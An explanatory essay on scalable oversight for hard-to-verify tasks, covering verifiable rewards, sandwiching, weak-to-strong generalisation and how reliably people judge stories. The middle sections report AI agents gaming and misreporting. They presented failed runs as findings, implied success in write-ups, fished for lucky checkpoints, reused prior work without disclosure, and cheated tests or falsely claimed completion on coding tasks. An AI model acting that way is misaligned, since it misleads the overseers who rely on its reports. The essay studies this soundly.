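# Scalable oversight for tasks that are hard to verify

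## What makes a task hard to check

Scalable oversight is the set of methods for supervising AI systems whose outputs people cannot judge well enough, or in sufficient number, without help. Most of this supervision happens during training. Developers have a language model attempt tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. For some tasks, a computer can score the attempts by running a piece of code and comparing the result with the right answer. No such test exists for a short story, a new board game or a report on whether an AI system is safe, so a person or another model has to judge the output. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) lists alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), diplomacy and moral philosophy among the beneficial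 uses of AI that depend on such tasks.

### Training on a score

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt, such as a request for a story about a lighthouse, the policy writes several outputs. The outputs differ because a language model picks each next word partly at random. A scorer gives each output a number, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from that number to get the output's advantage. Three stories with scores of 40, 60 and 80 have an average of 60, so their advantages are −20, 0 and +20. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make the third story more likely and the first less likely, and moves on to the next prompt.

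For a single step, Ye and Benton use this approximation:

change in an output's probability ≈ η × its current probability × its advantage

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. With η at 0.005, the 80-point story becomes 10 per cent more likely and the 40-point story 10 per cent less likely. Many implementations also divide the advantage by the spread of the group's scores, which changes the step's size but not its direction. Only differences within the group matter, so a scorer who takes ten points off every story does no damage, but one who ranks the stories wrongly causes each step to move the policy towards the worse story.

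In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a verifier, a procedure that checks reliably and with little compute whether an output is correct. Examples include unit tests, which run code on cases with known answers, and programs that check mathematical proofs. The score is usually 1 or 0. If one of three attempts at a prompt passes, the average score is 1/3, and the advantages (each score minus the average) are +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. If all three fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. RLVR has brought large gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming.

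When a task has no verifier, developers need a judge, which is a person or model that scores or compares outputs. To train on human preferences, developers usually have people read two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each output a single score. The reward model scores thousands of the policy's outputs, so the policy trains on an estimate of what people would prefer rather than on their actual judgments. The score used in training is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality developers want. A verifier's score is also a proxy, since code can pass every test and still be unreadable, but it is usually a much closer one.

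### What "hard to verify" can mean

*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives a working standard for verifiable tasks, drawn from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for testing AI agents. A program has to reject almost every wrong solution and accept almost every right one. Two experts who read only the task description should also be able to write checkers that pass the same solutions. Bercovich advises reviewers to reject a task such as "make this game more fun", for which two designers could easily write quite different checkers. Tasks with a definite answer can also fall short, because task authors often build the checker from their own solution, and it then rejects other correct ones.

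A task can miss this standard for different reasons. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places questions about games on two axes, which are how much computation the answer takes and how hard it is to say what quantity would count as an answer. Whether a game is cooperative or competitive is easy on both. The expected payoff for the first player has a fairly clear meaning, but finding it can require working through a great many possible games. Whether the game is fun is hard on both axes. The paper takes its example of a question that is hard to define but easy to compute from utilitarian ethics, where it is hard to settle what number to put on a human life or an irreplaceable work of art, but easy to add the numbers up once they exist. A faster computer helps with finding the expected payoff but not with defining fun.

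Tasks can also be divided by whether experts agree on the answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) takes the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" from a 2024 post by Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on which answers are correct, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) had earlier defined a fuzzy task as one for which no simple algorithm gives an adequate score for training. Story-writing is one of its examples.

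A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues class object recognition in images as fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes an image show a bus, yet almost anyone can tell whether it does. They therefore separately distinguish tasks that are easy to supervise from tasks that are hard to supervise. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement of the output is systematically wrong, which is worse than being slow or varied. If each reader's score for a story is off by about 10 points in a random direction, the average of 25 independent readers is off by only about 2, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readers. But if all 25 overrate ornate prose by 10 points, their average is still 10 points too high. Similarly, polling more nineteenth-century physicists would not have corrected their widely held belief in the luminiferous aether,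 a supposed medium for light waves.

A task can also be hard to check because oversight is scarce. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on actions that no human could ever understand. He considers it more central that an AI system may take very many actions, each of which a person could understand after a long investigation, but too many to investigate them all. What matters then is how much oversight is available per action. Shlegeris grants that the distinction disappears for extremely subtle actions, because a check that would take more resources than the whole project is impossible in practice.

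Four outputs show how these properties combine. The placements below are rough, and the entries for human judgement are the most open to argument.

| Output | Computation needed | Saying what counts as good | Crisp or fuzzy | Human judgement of one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | Little | Easy | Crisp | Reliable, and seldom needed |
| Short story | Little beyond a reading | Hard | Fuzzy | Disputed |
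| Board game | Heavy: many plays | Easy for legal rules, hard for fun | Both, in different parts | Better after play than from the rules alone |
| Safety assessment | Heavy: many experiments | Hard, above all in weighing the evidence | Fuzzy | Systematically flawed, according to Bowkis and colleagues |

For the sorting program, a checker confirms that no item in the result is larger than the next and that the result holds the same items as the original list. A thousand successful tests do not prove that the program works on every list, but a formal proof can. Different properties of the board game need different checks. A computer can look for positions in which a player has no legal move, and simulated play can estimate whether the first player has an advantage. Such estimates are not always feasible. Collins and colleagues could estimate the payoff under optimal play for only 78 of their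 121 small strategy games.

The safety assessment is also hard to check, but for a different reason. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, it estimates the probability that a new AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. Whether the system has such an objective is a question with a true answer, which may not be the case when someone asks which of two stories is better. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) distinguishes tasks that are fuzzy because the goal is unclear from those that are fuzzy because nobody can easily tell whether a clear goal has been reached. The direct way to find out about the AI system would be to release it and watch what it does, and Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls tasks of this sort "unsafe to verify".

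The sources seem to contradict each other about stories. Ye and Benton describe writing 1,000-word stories as "highly subjective" and "decidedly difficult-to-verify". Bowkis and colleagues cite writing as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise, meaning that people can give a reliable training signal. Much of the conflict comes from how they use these terms. Readers can be competent to judge a story even if it has no verifier, as with the picture of the bus. Ye and Benton also use "hard-to-supervise" more broadly than Bowkis and colleagues, to include work that experts can judge well but not often enough. The remaining question is whether people judge fiction reliably. Bowkis and colleagues assert that human judgement of writing is reliable but don't measure it, and "writing" covers both a polite email and a story whose ending depends on something left unsaid on the first page. Their classification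 holds for fiction only if suitable readers agree with one another, or at least disagree in ways that average out.

### The price of expert judgement

Even if every expert reader were perfectly reliable, there would not be enough of them. Judging 100,000 stories at 20 minutes each would take about 33,000 hours of expert time. Both the number of stories and the time per story are assumptions. The number of stories follows Ye and Benton, who trained policies directly on the scores of an expert (a stronger model, in their experiments) and used up to roughly 100,000 scored outputs. They consider this procedure impractical for real training. The 20 minutes include about five for reading a thousand words, with the rest for thinking and writing a verdict.

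100,000 stories × 20 minutes = 2,000,000 minutes ≈ 33,000 hours

Having one expert read each story would take about 33,000 hours for one training run on one kind of writing. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about twenty experts working full time for a year. Having three experts read each story, to smooth out differences in taste, would raise the total to 100,000 hours. Games take even longer to check. Having four players spend an hour on each of 100,000 games would take 400,000 hours, and a single play gives only weak evidence about a game.

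Slow judgements also hold up training. The policy changes during training, so developers cannot collect all the judgements in advance; they need judgements of the stories that the policy writes now. Suppose the 100,000 stories come in 200 rounds of 500. Twenty experts need a little over eight hours to judge each round, so training stops for a working day 200 times. Shlegeris distinguishes these two problems with oversight as low throughput (too few judgements for the budget) and high latency (judgements that arrive too late). A cheaper judge can ease both, and so could a policy that learns more from each judgement. Shlegeris thinks developers of very capable models may do best with far fewer and far more expensive judgements than they collect today.

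### Is checking easier than producing?

Most proposals for scalable oversight rest on the idea that it takes less skill to evaluate a piece of work than to produce it. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) defends this as a general principle. In computer science, the class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", and P contains those it can solve quickly. Most researchers believe NP is larger, though nobody has proved it. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in. A customer can tell which smartphone is better without being able to build one. A programmer who would not have found a bug can confirm it once someone points to the line and supplies an input that triggers it.

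The bug also shows the limit of the principle. Confirming one flaw is easy because the flaw comes with evidence, but a claim that the program has no flaws comes with no comparable evidence, so the checker may have to search everywhere. Leike proposes an AI assistant that finds the bugs, but he concedes that the person and the assistant together might still miss some. An editor can likewise quickly confirm that a character who died in one scene speaks in the next, but no single sentence proves that the story works as a whole. This problem matters most for the safety assessment, because its purpose is to establish that something is absent.

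Leike himself names exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and writing one's own signature is easier than deciding whether a given scribble is genuine. (A listener replied that digital signatures work the other way round, because anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can make it.) Economic policy is a more worrying case, since Leike doubts that anyone has a good way to tell which policies are good. A policy's effects come late and are hard to separate from everything else that happens. Much research is hard to judge for the same reasons, which makes his further claim that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce harder to accept without evidence.

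Bercovich reports that the problem in a benchmark task tends to be straightforward but the verifier is tricky, because solvers keep finding valid approaches that its author didn't foresee. Writing a good verifier can take more work than solving the task, even though running it is easy.

How hard a task is to check also depends on whether the judge is evaluating an outcome or a single step towards it. Cotra notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Training still worked because the rules determine who won. A game designer has no such signal, because the rules of a new game determine who won each match but not whether it was worth playing.

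Even where checking work is easier than producing it, checking may still be too hard for people to do reliably. Leike illustrates this with a graph in which the difficulty of tasks that AI can attempt rises with progress, while the difficulty of tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays constant. Checking can also take longer than producing when a machine does the work. An editor may need 20 minutes to assess a story that took a writer a week, and still needs 20 minutes when a language model writes one in seconds.

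### Sandwiching and the performance gap

To test an oversight method, researchers need tasks on which the supervisor struggles but the right judgement is available. Cotra proposes placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, an arrangement called sandwiching. The less capable group supervises the model with whatever help the method provides, and the more capable group sets the standard for grading the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people who are fluent in only one of English and French try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people could. A version for fiction might have inexperienced readers train a model with help from an AI assistant, and seasoned editors grade the model's stories.

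The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a weak baseline and the best achievable result that a method closes:

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

Suppose editors give an average score of 55 to stories from a policy trained by unaided novices, 70 to stories from one trained by novices with an assistant, and 75 to stories from one trained by the editors themselves. The assistant then closes (70 − 55) / (75 − 55) = 0.75, or 75 per cent, of the gap between unaided novices and editors. A value of 0 means the method added nothing to the baseline, and a negative value means it made the results worse.

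A PGR figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the untrained policy scored 40 and the experimenter measured from there, the same result would be 30/35, or 86 per cent. Published studies use different baselines. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes experiments that use the weak supervisor's performance as the baseline. Ye and Benton appear to measure from the untrained policy, because training on their weak judge alone recovers 8 per cent of the gap for stories. Small gaps also make PGR sensitive to grading errors. If the ceiling is only two points above the baseline, a one-point grading error changes PGR by 50 percentage points.

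Sandwiching also needs a trusted expert, and Leike objects that for some tasks there will eventually be no better-qualified human to hire. Until then, the tasks that do have trusted labels may be unrepresentative. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that his group at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His best guess at the cause was that the fuzzy tasks the group had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve.

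## The gap between checkable and open-ended work, and how far skill carries over

In late 2026, AI systems settle open questions in mathematics with proofs that a computer can check line by line. People grade research articles and graphics from the same generation of systems as below an ordinary employee's standard. This gap matters for oversight because one popular plan is to train models on checkable work and rely on the skill carrying over to everything else.

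### Proofs, games and long software tasks

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical argument only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computers, using a research system that runs on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had the proof by the third day, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions about a large input, a quantum computer cannot answer on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, who made the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through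 and understood it.

*Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but his argument runs to more than a hundred pages and relies on a large body of earlier work, all of which has to be written out in formal detail before a computer can check it.

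Models score near the maximum on problems with a definite answer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

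People who work with these models also get more done when progress is easy to measure. In the pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Participants could tell at once from the script's running time whether a change had helped.

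The same pattern appears in games, at least in playing them. Every run of the strategy game Slay the Spire ends in a win or a loss. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty.

### Work that people have to grade

Epoch AI, the research group that publishes that newsletter, also tests models on work its own staff do regularly. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task had a rubric listing the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would hand a task over to a model that met every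 criterion. At 65 per cent, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A grader who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

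These averages reflect a selection effect. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, the results will always show models failing at the tasks that remain.

Epoch tested newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests they may be unreliable judges. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of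 benchmark results. The index evidently doesn't measure much of what makes one of them better at an analyst's daily work.

In Epoch's other test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The two agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time for experiments, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

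On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains made outside the task's rules, Owen and Bye credit it with 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents nevertheless submitted write-ups that implied success. They described their mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

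Agents failed in a similar way in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). They worked on two research questions from unpublished projects, and those projects' researchers judged the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access and a $3,000 budget for calls to the model, according to R&D World, a trade magazine. They did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in the same ways.

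METR's time-horizon report finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI at work, describes asking Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. From that single prompt, it made a video with a twist ending, which he puts at the level of a human expert. He still finds areas where the model falls well behind people, but he says the shortcomings are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. His verdict on the video is one enthusiastic user's opinion of one output, without a human-made video for comparison. Still, it suggests that creative quality has risen far enough that finding the remaining faults takes a careful judge.

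### Why the gap exists

Cost explains much of the gap between checkable and open-ended work. If a set of unit tests takes one second to run, one computer can check 100,000 attempts at a program in about 28 hours. Under the assumptions used earlier, experts would need about 33,000 hours to judge 100,000 stories. Developers can therefore run far more training on programs than on stories for the same money.

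An exact check also makes rare successes useful. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 per cent of its attempts and makes 500 of them. It will produce five correct solutions on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. A verifier rewards only the correct solutions. A judge that accepts every correct solution and also 5 per cent of the wrong ones would reward about 25 wrong solutions (0.05 × 495) along with the five correct ones, so five-sixths of the reward would go to mistakes. If the model were right half the time, the same judge would accept 250 correct solutions and about 12 wrong ones, and its errors would hardly matter. An imperfect judge thus does the most damage on tasks the model rarely solves, which are where developers most want it to improve.

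A failed check can also show where the fault lies. Lean rejects a proof at a particular step, and a failing unit test shows which input broke the program. But a reader who says the ending of a story is weak has not identified the earlier scene that caused the problem. Exact errors help during use as well as in training, because a system can fix the faulty step and try again, for days if necessary, until the proof passes.

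Epoch's post-training test complicates this account, because the agents had a score to improve and still failed. But each measurement required a training run, which gave them few chances to learn, and scores varied by chance from one run to the next. Both agents exploited this variation by rerunning nearly identical experiments. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model during training). If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score, on average, about 1.5 points above the method's true mean, which the agent or its reader could mistake for a real improvement.

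Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by reimplementing part of SDPO, without disclosing this, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results.

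The gap may also have causes that have little to do with rewards. Developers may have put more effort into code and mathematics, which customers pay for and rivals use to compare models. Office work also depends on context that an employee picks up over months and a model has to gather from a folder of files. Epoch's graphic designer, for example, knows which charts colleagues have rejected before. If missing context is the main reason a model's chart looks wrong, a better judge in training would help only a little.

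Part of the gap also comes from how people measure it. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people, tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes serve as training targets. Their own test requires finished professional work, which makes partial progress hard to see. Suppose a report has ten requirements and a model meets each one 80 per cent of the time, independently. The whole report is acceptable in only 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of cases. If the model improves to 95 per cent on each requirement, the figure rises to 60 per cent. A manager who only accepts or rejects whole reports would see mostly failures for a long time, followed by rapid improvement.

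Researchers who study automated research also tend to choose tasks with a clear score, so their experiments measure progress precisely, but only on the parts of research that were already measurable. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting eight days, on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The company, which builds tools for AI training, values the contest's tight feedback but isn't strongly convinced that methods developed there would scale or be used in real training.

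### Counting on transfer from checkable tasks

If training models on proofs and programs also made them better at fiction, diplomacy and safety research, developers could do without good judges for those tasks. *We are near the end of the exponential* is a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Bowkis and colleagues cite it for the suggestion that continued reinforcement learning on a widening range of largely verifiable tasks will bring skill in other domains, including fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

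Some skills plausibly carry over from checkable to open-ended work. A model that has learned to keep to a plan over hundreds of steps, notice contradictions and abandon a failing approach could use these skills to plot a novel. Models also already write well, although no verifier scores prose.

Bowkis and colleagues, who class writing as easy to supervise, dispute that models' skill at writing is evidence of transfer from mathematics. They argue that reinforcement learning on similar tasks, scored by human feedback or by the model's own critiques, is enough to explain it. If they are right, skill at writing gives no reason to expect skill at judging safety evidence, for which human feedback is unreliable.

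Their explanation is reasonable, but they offer no experiment to support it. Commercial models receive both kinds of training, so their good prose fits either account. METR's finding of progress on tasks that are hard to score also fits both. A cleaner test would be to train a copy of one model on verifiable tasks alone, then have readers compare stories from the original and the copy without knowing which wrote which.

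*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives partial evidence on whether skill carries over. It covers more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning, and most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. The researchers then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Those trained by reinforcement learning also did well outside mathematics, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. So the training method matters as well as the subject, and practice in mathematics need not harm other skills. But the tests outside mathematics covered tasks such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, all scored by a program, so they don't show whether the model got better or worse at writing stories.

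Bad habits may carry over too. A policy trained against a verifier learns whatever passes, and when it cannot do a task, cheating may be the only way to pass. Bowkis and colleagues collect figures from the developers' own reports on two models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Programmers can catch this by reading the code, but the same habit would be much harder to spot in a safety assessment.

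Developers can also choose a training task that resembles the one they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call these the training proxy and the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The proxy has right answers, and a model that predicts them well may have learned something about what drives other models' behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model learns to predict the results of flawed tests.

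### Learning from easier tasks and weaker supervisors

Transfer has worked better when the two tasks are of the same kind. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard ones. Hard examples are expensive to label and their labels contain more mistakes, so it can even be better to collect easy examples. All these questions had known answers, though, and a hard science question resembles an easy one more closely than a novel resembles a paragraph. For example, a model that has learned to end a 200-word story well has had no practice at setting up an ending 5,000 words in advance.

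Weak-to-strong generalisation concerns the supervisor's ability instead of the task's difficulty. It occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard experiment, with a small model standing in for the human supervisor:

1. Train the small model on correct answers.
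2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find the ceiling.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures the result against a baseline of the small model's own performance. Burns and colleagues found a PGR of roughly 50 per cent on language tasks when a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, which is four years newer than GPT-2.

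A large model can beat its teacher because it already learned much of what the task requires in its initial training. Suppose the small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and makes inconsistent errors on sarcastic ones. The simplest rule that fits most of its labels is the correct one, and the large model can already tell praise from complaint. Burns and colleagues strengthened this effect by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the large model for confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. PGR on the language tasks then rose to nearly 80 per cent with the largest gap between the models.

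This works much less well if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. If the labels consistently favour ornate prose, a capable model will learn "ornate is better", because that simple rule fits the labels. Burns and colleagues also worry that future models may imitate human supervisors' errors more easily than the models in the experiment imitated the small model's errors, because text written by people makes up most of a model's initial training.

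The study's weakest results came from reward modelling, where the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. PGR was only about 10 per cent and almost never exceeded 20. For example, if the baseline is 60 and the ceiling is 70, a PGR of 10 per cent means a score of 61. Of the tasks in the study, which also included chess puzzles, this one comes closest to judging stories. The models are now very old, so the results are little guide to what current ones would achieve. But they fit with Leike's report that his group made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025.

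By 2026 AI agents had taken over some of this research. Once a dataset has correct labels, a program can compute PGR, so agents can score each training method they try. Bowkis and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2026) as an example of agents optimising such a metric, which humans had chosen. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to propose their own metrics, with flaws that people are less likely to notice, and every later project that optimises such a metric would inherit its flaws. Even a sound metric measures performance only on the tasks used to compute it, so a method that recovers the whole gap on film reviews may not do so on other tasks.

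### When nobody can grade the true task

Every experiment in the previous section ended with a comparison against correct answers. Hard-to-supervise tasks have no trusted set of answers, so researchers cannot directly measure whether a skill has transferred to them. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when it will happen. The other is to develop better evaluation of the true task, for instance through scalable oversight, which could confirm that training on the proxy task had worked. The second makes transfer depend on the methods it was supposed to replace, although checking a sample of a model's work takes far less judging than training on all of it.

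Even if skill transfers successfully during testing, it may not carry over to real use, where the tasks and circumstances differ. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this step because developers can keep training a model on data from real use, though that also requires someone to score the new data correctly.

Researchers can practise on tasks whose answers someone already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can grade and novices cannot, as in sandwiching, and finished research projects that a model has not yet read about. Epoch's post-training test and the study by Kirgis and colleagues both use finished projects. Such tests go out of date quickly because new models may have read the answers. Between the design of Epoch's test and its publication, developers released models that had probably done so. Finished projects are also ones that people were able to complete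 and assess, whereas the concern about safety research is with arguments that people cannot follow.

Fiction may be the easier case for testing whether skill carries over. Readers can compare stories a model wrote before and after training on proofs, and if their judgements are reliable, the comparison can show whether the training improved the model's fiction.

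## How reliably people judge stories and other creative work

Developers check an automated judge of stories against human verdicts, so the check is only as reliable as those verdicts. Whether fiction is as easy to supervise as Bowkis and colleagues assert also depends on how reliably people judge it.

### Measuring agreement

Two people who answer a yes-or-no question about a story by tossing coins will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

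kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers each say yes to half the stories and agree on 70 per cent of them, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more readers. For numerical scores, researchers usually report a correlation, which is unaffected by whether one reader is harsher than another.

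In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), ten creative-writing experts judged 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models, now long out of date, wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts read each story and applied 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether it has a subtext as well as a surface meaning. Their agreement on individual tests, corrected for chance (kappa), averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for subtext and for originality of theme. They agreed better on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

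Much of this agreement reflects the large gap between the *New Yorker* stories, which passed 85 per cent of the tests, and the models' stories, which passed between 9 and 30 per cent. On subtext, the pass rates were 89 per cent for the magazine and between 3 and 11 per cent for the models. If each expert had known only a story's source and had said yes at random at that source's pass rate, kappa for subtext would still have been about 0.65, almost exactly the observed figure. The same calculation gives 0.28 for coherence, again close to the observed figure. For originality of theme it gives only 0.43, which is below the observed figure, so the experts evidently agreed about individual stories too. During training, every story in a group comes from the same policy, so a judge has to detect much smaller differences than those between a 2023 chatbot's stories and *The New Yorker*'s.

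### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared how experts and lay readers judged the same texts. Writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) and language models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. Some of the AI passages came from models given only instructions and sample excerpts, and others came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had each fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works. The judges, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers, saw one human and one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written.

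| Readers | AI passages | Chose the AI passage | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Instructions and samples only | 27% | 0.41 |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | Instructions and samples only | 57% | 0.08 |
| General | Fine-tuned on the author | 70% | 0.12 |

The percentages for passages written from instructions and samples are converted from the odds ratios that the researchers report. The two groups had opposite preferences on those passages, so a developer's choice of readers would have decided which kind of prose the training rewarded. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, although by different margins.

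The general readers barely agreed with one another. A kappa of 0.08 means that two of them picked the same passage about 55 per cent of the time. Their preference for AI prose is still clear, because thousands of judgements can reveal a small overall preference even when the verdict on any one pair is unpredictable. In a *New York Times* quiz that the researchers cite, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. A result like this helps to compare two writers, but training a model requires identifying which of several stories is better.

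Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, used 101 readers' ratings from five earlier datasets to look for the cause of such splits. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of topics and swings in emotion, and trained a separate model for each reader to predict that reader's choices from these features. The readers fell into two clusters. Most lay readers were in the first, where readability and rich vocabulary mattered most. Most critics and professional writers were in the second, where the development of themes and varied rhetoric and emotion mattered more. Literature students were in both.

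The clusters may partly reflect the material, because each dataset had its own readers and its own stories. Lay readers rated synopses written by a small model and by ordinary people, while some of the critics compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. A feature that hardly varies within a set of stories cannot help predict readers' choices among them. The comparison by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs.

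### The consensual assessment technique

Psychologists who study creativity have worked on the problem of agreement between judges for decades. In 1982 Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, which treats the combined opinion of experts in a field as the best available measure of how creative a work is. People make something in response to a prompt, and a panel of experts rates the results. The experts work alone, without a list of criteria, and score each work relative to the others in the set. Scores from different sets therefore can't be compared, but the training method described earlier doesn't need such comparisons because it uses only differences within a group.

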